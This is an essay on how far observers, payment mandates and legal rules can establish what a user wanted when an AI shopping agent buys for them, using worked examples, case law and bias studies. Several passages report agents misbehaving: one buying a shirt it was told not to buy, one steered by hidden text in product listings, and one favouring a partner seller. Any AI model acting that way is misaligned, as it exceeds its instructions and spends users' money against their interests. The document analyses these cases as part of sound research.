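Kaushik lists what fraud teams, dispute handlers and regulators need to know about an agent's purchase: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A mandate can establish all three, but they don't include whether the user wanted what arrived.

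### A racket and some balls

Mastercard's example of autonomous mode is a request for a racket and some balls from Tennis Warehouse for under $300. Suppose the shop stocks 40 rackets at up to $280 and ten kinds of balls at under $20 a can, and the mandate allows any one racket with any one can. The agent could then buy any of 400 different baskets and satisfy the mandate.

In mathematical terms, the mandate is a set of permitted transactions:

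M = {x : x comes from Tennis Warehouse, contains one racket and one can of balls, and costs under $300}

The shop or the card network checks a purchase x for compliance, which means x belongs to M. Compliance is a yes-or-no property, whereas intent is a ranking of baskets by how happy the user would be with each. Two customers can sign the same mandate and rank its contents in opposite ways, as in this invented example.

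| Basket | Price | In M? | A beginner's ranking | A club player's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic racket, practice balls | $65 | Yes | 1st | 4th |
| Mid-range racket, standard balls | $160 | Yes | 2nd | 3rd |
| Tournament racket, match balls | $295 | Yes | 3rd | 2nd |
| Better tournament racket, reduced from $500, match balls | $305 | No | 4th | 1st |

If the agent buys the $295 basket, the purchase complies, but it is the beginner's least favourite of the three options. The club player gets a good purchase, but would gladly have paid another $10 for the racket in the last row. A user may therefore rank a compliant purchase last or prefer one that does not comply. Similarly, the checkout mandate in AP2's own example accepts red shoes or blue shoes with a pair of socks, but has nowhere to record which colour the customer prefers.

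The signature doesn't help an observer decide which customer it is dealing with. A valid check on the $295 basket is equally certain for both, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The observer can still learn something from the terms of the mandate and from the agent's choice, and Bayes' rule shows where each comes in:

odds after = odds before × P(M | club player) / P(M | beginner) × P(x | M, club player) / P(x | M, beginner)

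The first ratio after the starting odds compares how likely each customer is to sign these limits. If club players were three times as likely as beginners to set a limit of $300, an observer who began with even odds would be 75% sure that the customer was a club player. The second ratio compares how likely the agent is to pick this basket for each customer, which depends on the agent's habits. If the agent spends up to whatever limit it has, this ratio is 1. Both steps rely on inference from behaviour, which the mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.

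The same problem arises in Ana's case. Her agent may have treated her £120 ceiling as a budget to use up, but a mandate with that limit would still accurately record what she said. She could read the draft carefully and find nothing to correct, because the misunderstanding is about which of the permitted pairs she would prefer.

How much the mandate reveals depends on what she signed, as her possible complaints show.

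| Ana's complaint | She signed limits | She signed the finished basket |
|---|---|---|
| "I never asked for shoes" | Contradicts the mandate | Contradicts the mandate |
| "I never agreed to £115" | She agreed to any price under £120 | Contradicts the mandate |
| "I wanted the £70 pair" | Compatible with the mandate | Compatible with the mandate if nobody showed her that pair |

Signing the finished basket limits the agent to a single permitted purchase, so it has no choice left to get wrong. Ana's approval then shows that she accepted the £115 pair, although she may have preferred one she never saw. Getting this extra evidence takes more of Ana's time, since she has to look at the shoes after all.

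A more detailed mandate is a possible compromise. AP2 lets developers define new types of limit if they also supply the rule for checking them. Someone could define "the cheapest acceptable pair in this shop", which would turn part of Ana's ranking into a limit. But she would have to know in advance that she wanted this, and the shop would have to run a check that might lose it the sale of a more expensive pair. A shop must also treat any type of limit it doesn't recognise as unmet, so a mandate with an unusual limit will often end in an error until most shops support that limit. Agents therefore have a reason to stick to the common limits on price, shop and product.

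### Limits that stay with the provider

Some of what the user said may never reach the shop or the bank. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), the Fortune article that proposed linking three companies' records, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, through a shopping account the user gave it general access to weeks earlier. The retailer sees valid access and completes the order, while the instruction not to buy "remains inside the AI agent provider".

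The example concerns this kind of general account access. Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of the requirements for solving the problem. If the retailer required a mandate, the order for the shirt would fail because the agent would not have one. The objection is stronger for more detailed preferences. A preference for the cheaper of two adequate pairs, for example, fits none of the standard limits, so it stays in the conversation with the provider.

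A Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would have the US standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the different companies' records.

Worldpay, a large payment processor, endorsed Verifiable Intent at its launch but makes a similar criticism of signatures in general. In *Agentic commerce needs trust layer no one owns*, Worldpay writes that "A signature proves provenance, not intent". For example, a registry of agents can confirm which agent signed a request, but not whether somebody had manipulated that agent.

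### The case for bounded error

Supporters of mandates can accept all this and still defend them by arguing that an agent doesn't need to make the best choice every time, as long as its worst choice is tolerable and the parties can establish afterwards what happened. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* takes this approach because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. AP2 relies on the signed limits to keep the financial damage from a bad choice "strictly bounded".

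A signed limit does cap overspending, and the user can calculate the cap. If Ana wanted the £70 pair, a limit of £120 means that her agent can overspend by at most £50. A limit of £80 would reduce that to £10, but it would also prevent the agent from buying the £115 pair if she wanted that one. For repeat purchases, a mandate that allows up to $100 a month for 12 months caps spending at $1,200, provided someone keeps track of the total. These figures cover only money, and a pair that meets every limit can still give her blisters, which would make it worthless to her unless the shop takes it back.

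Signed instructions are also valuable as evidence. Fourez argues that a clear record of what the user authorised lets the parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly. That is plausible when the complaint is that the agent spent too much, used the wrong shop or had no authority at all, because the parties can check the complaint directly against the mandate. Complaints about taste or value for money will be as hard to settle as before.

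Mandates therefore suit some purchases much better than others. Mastercard imagines a restaurant group that lets an agent restock fresh ingredients from approved suppliers for less than $3,000 a week. When the agent tries to buy a supplier's discounted bundle of vegetables, knives, glassware and spirits, the system approves the vegetables, blocks the alcohol and equipment, and asks the manager about an exception. The check works well here because businesses with purchasing rules tend to have already written down most of what they care about, which someone buying shoes for a walking weekend has rarely done.

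Supporters leave open who should be liable when an agent keeps to the formal terms of a mandate but does something the user did not believe they had authorised. Mastercard asks whether it should be the card issuer, the merchant, the platform or the agent's provider. Both specifications leave dispute resolution outside their scope, so neither covers this question.

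## The view that rules on authority and loss should replace inference

The fourth view addresses the question of liability that the payment protocols leave open. People have traded through human agents for centuries, and courts have settled the resulting disputes by asking whether the agent had authority and, if not, who should bear the loss. They have done this without determining what the principal privately wanted.

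### The agent who spends $150

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates authority with an example. A principal tells an agent to send a document so that it arrives by 10 a.m., and to spend up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. The agent has heard of recent problems with the Postal Service and chooses UPS. Actual authority covers the principal's instructions and also implied authority, which is whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Choosing UPS would probably fall within the agent's actual authority, even though the Postal Service was cheaper.

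Ana's case is similar. A human assistant who bought the £115 pair would have had actual authority if "under £120" could reasonably be read as permission to choose quality over price. A court would not need to know which pair she would have liked more.

If the agent spends $150 instead, it has exceeded its actual authority, and Riedl and Desai write that it would have to pay the extra $50. The carrier, however, has delivered the document and wants to keep its money. Its claim depends on apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If the principal has an account with the carrier and has paid several $150 bills that the same agent ran up, the carrier may rely on that history, despite a private $100 limit that it was never told about. But the carrier may not rely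 on the agent's word alone, and it loses its protection if it knew of the limit or had good reason to suspect one.

Agency law also covers wishes that nobody thought to state, because a human agent owes the principal loyalty. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The price is within the limit, but a human agent who did this would breach their duty.

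These rules assume an agent who accepts the duties and can pay the $50, and software can do neither. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of this law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a shopping agent is a legal agent only by analogy. Courts could extend the analogy or treat whatever the software does as the user's own act. In English banking law, these approaches can produce opposite results.

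### When a bank has to look behind the instruction

A bank normally has to carry out its customer's payment instructions promptly, even if they are unwise. English law makes an exception known as the Quincecare duty, after a case decided in 1988. Barclays had lent £400,000 to a company that planned to buy four chemist's shops, and the company's chairman diverted most of the money. The judge, Johan Steyn, held that a bank is "on inquiry" when it has reasonable grounds for believing that an agent is trying to defraud the customer. It must then check that the customer authorised the payment before acting on the agent's instruction. Steyn set the standard at what an ordinary prudent banker would notice, and he did not want the duty to obstruct everyday banking. He found that Barclays had met the standard.

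Daiwa, an investment bank, failed the test in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2019. It had paid out about $204 million of a company's money on its owner's instructions, despite many warning signs, including the owner's severe financial difficulties. The courts made Daiwa compensate the company but reduced the amount by a quarter because the company was partly at fault.

In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court decided how far the duty goes. Fiona Philipp and her husband had fallen for a fraud, and she instructed Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and stopped her. The court disagreed. Lord Leggatt explained the Quincecare duty as ordinary agency law. An agent who is defrauding the principal has no actual authority to do so, and a bank with good reason to suspect fraud cannot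 rely on apparent authority. When the customer gives the instruction personally, there is no agent whose authority the bank could doubt. The bank must pay, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving the instruction.

Lord Leggatt left it to Parliament and regulators to decide who should bear such losses. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund most victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000. The refund doesn't depend on whether the bank should have guessed what the customer would have wanted had she known the truth. But the rules cover only deception by fraudsters, so they would not help a customer whose agent made an honest mistake about what she wanted.

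A suspicious bank has to check with Ana if her AI agent legally counts as her agent. If it counts as her tool, the instruction is her own, and on the reasoning in *Philipp* the bank should pay. The duty to check is an awkward fit even in the first case, because an AI agent that misunderstands a request isn't defrauding anyone. But Lord Leggatt's reasoning rests on authority, so a court could extend it to an agent that had plainly exceeded its instructions.

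The warning signs would also have to change. Daiwa knew about one man's money troubles, but a shopping agent has no debts to raise suspicion, and the same software may act for millions of people. A better sign might be a notice from the provider that last week's update follows instructions hidden in product listings, which would give a bank grounds to doubt every payment by that version. The bank would then have to check with the customers themselves, because an agent that has misunderstood its user will confirm the mistaken payment.

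### Handing over access in the United States

US law relies less on suspicion. Regulation E, which governs debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out loses at most $50. The cap rises to $500 for slower reports, and later losses may have no cap if the consumer doesn't challenge a bank statement within 60 days.

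The presumption that Goodwin describes comes from an exception to this definition. The exception covers anyone to whom the consumer has given a card, PIN or login, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The regulation's official commentary applies the exception even when the person exceeds the authority given, and mentions relatives and co-workers. So if Ana banked in the United States, and her agent spent $150 against a limit of $100, she would probably be liable to the bank for all of it. Treating the agent as her tool would not help her, because she would then have made the transfer herself. The bank could also argue that she benefited, since the shoes arrived.

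The exception would not seem to apply to a hacker who steals the login from the agent, because Ana never gave the hacker access. The answer is less clear when a stranger manipulates the agent into paying, and may depend on whether a court decides that the agent or the stranger initiated the transfer.

Speakers at the Clearing House panel that PYMNTS covered noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. For credit cards, Regulation Z caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person lacked actual, implied and apparent authority. The old rules about agents therefore decide whether the cap applies. Credit-card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed and, subject to conditions on price and distance, withhold payment over a complaint against the shop. For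 debit cards, Regulation E gives no comparable right over unsatisfactory goods, so customers depend on the card networks' chargeback rules. Neither regulation helps Ana much if the shop sent exactly the shoes her agent ordered.

### What the banks now write in their terms

In November 2026, several US banks spelled out their customers' responsibility for AI agents. The evidence is best for Citi. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) confirms that the bank changed its online user agreement. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that customers who give an outside AI tool access to their accounts are responsible for what happens through it, even if the tool leaks their credentials or somebody hacks it. PNC also changed its terms, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. A Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도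 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), adds that Citi treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, and that Wells Fargo's terms were to take effect on 24 November. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) gives the same general picture. All these accounts appeared within three days of TechCrunch's and may partly depend on it.

The new terms support a policy of keeping agents out. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that the largest banks would let outside agents see accounts but not move money by themselves. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America says its restriction will last until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It also reports a commercial worry that agents could move customers'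 idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

Inteligencia points out that Citi's own agents are exempt from the added liability. A customer's risk on the same payment therefore depends on whose software made it. That may be defensible, since Citi can inspect only its own agents' logs, but it also gives customers a reason to avoid Citi's competitors.

A contract cannot simply override Regulation E. The statute behind it voids any agreement in which consumers waive their rights, and the official commentary bars banks from increasing a customer's liability because the customer was careless. The terms largely restate existing law where the agent itself overspends, but they go further on hacking, where the customer might otherwise be entitled to a refund. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are treating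 customers unfairly.

### Making the provider pay

At the Clearing House panel, an enforcement attorney from New York proposed instead that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This resembles the treatment of the human agent who owed $50, except that the software can't pay, so the company that built it and profits from it would pay. The provider also usually has the most complete trace, and it can correct a fault for all its users at once.

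In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user for making a vague request, the provider for misreading it, the seller whose agent negotiated the better deal, the platform that ranked the options or the company that processed the payment. Wagman, who founded an AI company, writes that no current rule determines which of them bears it.

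Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. The payment card industry set a precedent when it introduced chip cards. It made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A settled rule would also let companies price the risk and insure against it.

The chip-card rule relied on whether a terminal could read a chip, which anyone could check. The easiest way to prevent a bad holiday is more difficult to establish. If the user never mentioned the weekend, one more sentence from them would have been enough. If they did, the provider should have caught the mistake. Someone has to read the conversation to find out which happened. There may also be no provider to hold responsible if the user runs free software on their own computer. A provider that always had to pay might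 ask for approval of every purchase, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet already does, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Platforms and the user's delegate

Platforms must first decide whether to admit the agent at all. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that they ordinarily should. A person who is entitled to use a service should be able to use it through an authorised delegate, because the delegate claims no right beyond the user's own. In return, the agent should identify itself, its purpose and the person it acts for. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means available.

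This argument avoids most of the difficulty of inferring intent. Amazon would need to know that Ana had authorised the agent, but not whether she wanted the particular shoes. A technical credential alone wouldn't establish that authority, though. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that a system gave an agent permission, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority or who is responsible for it. A scheme such as Verifiable Intent would supply part of the evidence that Ana had authorised the agent.

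Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested these ideas in court. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

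The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision turned on how the assistant works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
3. The user's browser carries them out, and it alone communicates with Amazon.

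The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court took this to mean a person and held that the assistant is a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked for that outcome, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for its customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. A platform that wants to exclude a delegate on the grounds that the delegate may serve its user badly will need stronger, more concrete evidence.

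The ruling does not create a general right to send an agent. It was a preliminary judgment of Amazon's chances, the court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and an agent whose servers contact a shop directly might be treated differently. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service as a contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that later that month Amazon blocked Meta's AI, Muse, from its store and filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeals court. New technical facts could matter a lot because much of the August ruling depended on technical details.

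The Ninth Circuit and Citi both start from the idea that what an agent does is the user's own act. On that basis, Perplexity's users can enter the shop through their agent, and Citi's customers bear the loss. A user who relies on this idea to send an agent somewhere may find it hard to disown what the agent does there.

### How much inference the rules still need

The rules differ greatly in how much someone has to find out before applying them. Here is how several of them would treat Ana's complaint about the £115 shoes, if each applied to her.

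| Rule | Who bears the cost | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Ana | She gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it |
| Citi's terms | Ana | She gave an outside agent access |
| Provider pays if the agent exceeds its instructions | Probably Ana, since £115 is under £120 | What she told the agent, and how it could reasonably read that |
| Cheapest preventer pays | Ana, the provider or the shop | What went wrong, and who could most easily have stopped it |
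| UK right to cancel an online purchase | The shop refunds her, and she may pay the return postage | She cancelled within 14 days of delivery |

The UK right to cancel fits this view best. Ana can return the shoes because the agent misread her, because a seller steered the agent or because she changed her mind, and the shop doesn't need to know which. She would gain nothing by lying about what she had wanted. But the shop can reduce the refund if she has worn the shoes up a hill, and the right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. Lawyers and payment companies expect many complaints to involve such bookings.

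None of these rules tells a bank what Ana wanted, and sometimes it needs a view on that before there is any loss to allocate. A bank under a duty like Quincecare's has to decide, while the payment is waiting, whether its grounds for suspicion are reasonable. English judges don't use a formula, but the trade-off that Steyn described can be put roughly as a comparison. If p is the probability that something is wrong, L the loss if it is and c the cost of checking, the check is worthwhile when

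p × L > c

Say a check costs £10 in staff time and delay, and a steered purchase costs Ana £45. In the earlier invented example, 10% of agents' shoe purchases were steered, so with no other evidence the expected loss is £4.50. Knowing that the price was close to her limit raises the probability to 18% and the expected loss to about £8, which still doesn't justify a check. The shop's record of a page with hidden text raises the probability to 92% and the expected loss to about £41, which does justify one. So "on inquiry" is a threshold for the same kind of inference that the optimists and sceptics argue about. Whether a bank reaches it depends on the bank's trace, which in Ana's case includes neither her limit nor the shop's log.

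"Exceeded its instructions" is an easier test to apply when the limit is explicit, as when an agent spends $150 against a limit of $100. It is harder when the limit is only implied. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, although an instruction to buy groceries plausibly implies buying them at the best cost. But they add that during a bird flu outbreak, an agent would have to weigh high prices against going without a staple food, and the right choice is no longer obvious.

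Courts decide such cases by asking what a reasonable agent would have understood. This is still inference, but about what people generally mean by such a request, so a judge can do it without knowing this customer's private preferences. Courts openly adopt the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and apply them to everyone, including the unusual customer they don't fit.

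Who pays also affects who will try to find out what the user wants. A provider that bears the loss has a reason to learn whether Ana cares more about grip or price, and it can ask her in their conversation. If the loss falls on her bank, which can't see that conversation, the bank's cheapest protection may be to refuse her agent altogether.

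## How much the agent's own habits hide what the user wanted

Goal recognition and inverse planning developed around actors who pursue their own goals, such as a hunter, an alien in a maze or a person using a phone. Ana's agent buys trail shoes on her behalf. It follows her instructions but also has its own habits, so the purchase is evidence partly about her and partly about the agent. Optimists and sceptics disagree about how much an observer can still learn about her.

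### From a wish to an instruction to a purchase

An agent adds a stage to the inference, because Ana's wish affects the purchase only through what she tells the agent. For any one instruction, the observer multiplies the chance that she would give it by the chance that the agent would respond with this purchase. Adding up the results for every instruction she might have given, and putting the total into Bayes' rule, gives

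P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(instruction | goal) × P(action | instruction)

"Instruction" here has to cover everything the agent knows about Ana's wish, including anything it remembers from earlier conversations.

To use this formula, an observer must know how many customers have each wish, how customers with each wish phrase their requests, and what this agent does with each phrasing when it faces these listings. Suppose half of the customers who want the cheapest adequate pair type "trail shoes under £120", and the other half add the word "cheap". Of those who want the better pair, half type the same plain request and half add "good". The agent buys the £115 pair 10% of the time if the request includes "cheap", 90% if it includes "good" and 50% if it includes neither. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of the £115 purchase is then

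- under "cheapest adequate pair": 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
- under "best pair within budget": 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

With equal priors, an observer who sees only the purchase assigns a probability of 0.70 to "best pair". But Ana typed the plain request, which both kinds of customer type equally often, so an observer who can read it returns to 0.50. Once the instruction is known, the purchase adds no information, whatever the figures, because the agent knew her wish only through the instruction. The banks that want a record of customers' instructions are therefore asking for better evidence than any payment could give them, although in Ana's case even that record doesn't show which kind of customer she was.

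### When the agent takes whatever comes first

Suppose that Ana had made her wish perfectly clear. In the earlier example of inverse planning, the £115 purchase then had a likelihood ratio of 7.4 in favour of "best pair". Now suppose that the agent takes the first-listed pair 60% of the time, whatever she wants, and otherwise chooses as before. When the £115 pair is listed first, the chance that the agent buys it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65 if she wanted the cheapest, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.95 if she wanted the best.

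| Agent and page | Chance of buying at £115 if she wanted the cheapest | Chance if she wanted the best | Likelihood ratio | "Best pair", starting from 50% | "Best pair", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Habit, £115 pair listed first | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Habit, £70 pair listed first | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Habit, either order equally likely | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

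The habit hides what the user wanted only when it favours the item the agent bought. If the £70 pair came first and the agent still bought the other, it must have been choosing on the merits that time, and the purchase is as informative as it would be without the habit. The shop knows the order of its own listings, so it can sometimes learn a great deal from a purchase that the bank learns little from.

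Repeated purchases reveal less about what the user wanted when the agent has a habit of its own. Without the habit, three expensive purchases raised the shop's estimate from 20% to 99%. With it, the same three purchases raise the estimate to only 44% if the more expensive item came first each time, even if the habit affects each purchase independently.

### Reading the instruction as evidence

The formula needs the probability that someone with a given wish would phrase it in a given way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models this for robots, whose designers state a goal by writing a reward function. It argues that the written function is evidence of what the designer wants and should not be treated as the definition of it.

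In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through. A robot that considers how she came to write the function will recognise that the places she had in mind contained no lava, so adding a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. It therefore can't tell whether she minds lava, and if it is cautious it goes round.

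In the notation of the formula above, with g for the goal and i for the instruction, their assumption is

P(i | g) ∝ exp(β × V(g, i))

V(g, i) is how well things would turn out, judged by the true goal, if the agent followed the instruction in the situation the person had in mind. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the choice of words, and β now measures how good the person is at giving instructions. Bayes' rule then yields

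P(g | i) ∝ P(g) × exp(β × V(g, i)) / Z(g)

where Z(g) adds up exp(β × V(g, j)) over every instruction j that the person could have given. Dividing by Z(g) means that an instruction supports a goal only so far as it serves that goal better than the other available instructions would have.

Suppose Ana could have typed "under £120" or "under £80", and expected her agent to buy the best pair within the limit. If she knew that the shop sold pairs at £70 and £115, her choice of the higher limit is strong evidence that she wanted the better pair. With the same values as before (2 units between the pairs, and β at 1), the likelihood ratio is 7.4. But she may have thought that adequate trail shoes start at about £110, and so expected a limit of £80 to get her nothing. She would then have typed "under £120" whichever kind of shopper she was, and the ratio is 1.

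The same instruction can therefore be good evidence of what Ana wanted or no evidence at all, depending on the prices she had in mind. It also depends on what she expected of the agent, since a user who has learned that her agent spends up to the limit will set a lower one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a reasonable starting point because a robot's makers know where they tested it. Ana's bank has no comparable record of the prices she had in mind, and she may not have thought of any if she uses an agent to avoid looking at shoes.

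### An agent's beliefs and an agent's preferences

An observer might hope to explain the agent's habits and correct for them. Economists have studied a similar problem with human delegates. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) models a principal who hands a decision to an expert, as when a president appoints a minister. The expert starts with an opinion about which option is best and can put effort into learning more.

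A simple version shows why the opinion matters. Let the right choice be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent that starts out 90% sure that the dearer shoes are better expects 0.9 without checking, so reading the reviews is worth at most 0.1 to it. If reading them costs 0.2, the agent skips them and buys the dearer pair every time. An agent that starts at 50% would pay up to 0.5, so it reads them. (Hence the paper's title: a principal can do better with an expert who is less sure than she is, because that expert investigates more.)

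An agent with no opinion about price but a large enough commission on the more expensive pair will also skip the reviews and buy that pair every time. In their full model, where the expert chooses how much to learn and about what, Ilinov and colleagues find that biased beliefs and biased preferences can lead to the same choices. It follows that an outsider cannot identify both from choice probabilities alone. This result covers delegates who weigh the effort of gathering information in a particular way, so it is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, which apply to any actor, but it shows the same kind of ambiguity about the agent's own beliefs and preferences.

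The agent's reason for choosing the £115 pair may not matter much for inferring Ana's intent. The formula uses only how often the agent buys that pair on a given instruction, whatever the reason. But the reason matters if the agent's circumstances change. If the shop added a clear comparison of the two soles, an agent that had assumed expensive shoes are better might switch, while one working for commission would not. The reason would also matter to a court, since a human agent who favours a seller for private gain breaches the duty of loyalty, while one who misjudges quality may not.

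### What happens when only the page changes

The 60% habit was a made-up example, but experimenters have measured real habits by changing how they present the same products to an agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop called ACES that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. The agents had to pick something that would suit a typical person. The researchers then fitted a choice model with the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, in which every position, tag and attribute raises or lowers a product's value.

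With eight identical products and no position habit, an agent would pick each place 12.5% of the time. The fitted model implies these shares instead:

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

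Only GPT-4.1 showed anything like a tendency to choose the first-listed item. The position on the page where an item was most likely to be chosen varied by model, so an observer who knew the listings but not the model would not know how to correct for position.

An "Overall Pick" tag from the platform also raised a product's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%. The effects of position and tags persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

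For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Claude Sonnet 4 might face a £115 pair of shoes and a £70 pair that it would rate equally at the same price and in the same place. The fitted figures imply that it would buy the £115 pair about 60% of the time if that pair sat directly above the other, and about 12% of the time if it sat directly below. These numbers are rough because Ana's price gap is probably wider than the price changes in the experiment. They also describe products that differ in many respects. When price was the only difference, the agents mostly chose the cheaper item, though GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time.

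A second study from the same year shows how much a habit can depend on the set-up. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, message them and accept offers. It reports that when the search results held three identical businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions, although both had shown clear position habits in ACES. But every model tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and the third hardly ever. A shop's listings don't show the order in which offers arrived. If Ana's agent had asked several sellers for a price, it might have chosen the £115 pair because that seller's system replied fastest.

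Newer models tend to favour items from particular sites. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on thousands of requests for products, hotels and academic papers, using live web search. The researchers ran every rotation of each list of results, so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared items that met the same requirements. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. For instance, all of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

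These preferences could outweigh the request. The researchers looked at cases where the agent chose only one of two items, and one met one fewer requirement than the other. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (median) when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a site the agent avoided, but 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Relabelling an item with a favoured site's name made the agents choose it more often, so the name itself had an effect. Missing details seem to be part of the cause, since the effect shrank when the researchers supplied them.

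The models also largely agreed on which sites to favour, which weakens one of the sceptics' remedies. Kim and colleagues narrow down a person's preferences by comparing several actors with the same goal, but if two companies' agents share a bias towards the same shop, their agreement is little evidence of what the customer wants. Brand names can also bias an agent's choices. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) varied brand, quality and position in 14,395 trials with three models and found that all three factors affected the recommendations. Position explained about five times as much of the variation as whether the brand was real or fictional, and a real brand helped most when the product was mid-quality.

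Other results suggest that position matters less. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. By this measure, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price on price-sensitive models, 14% on GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% on two small models that largely ignored price. A 3.2% premium on a £70 pair is about £2, far too little to explain a £115 purchase. Most of those models were old by the time of the audit, but *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports that most models had little position bias when they chose independently from randomly ordered lists, and that the humans in the study had more.

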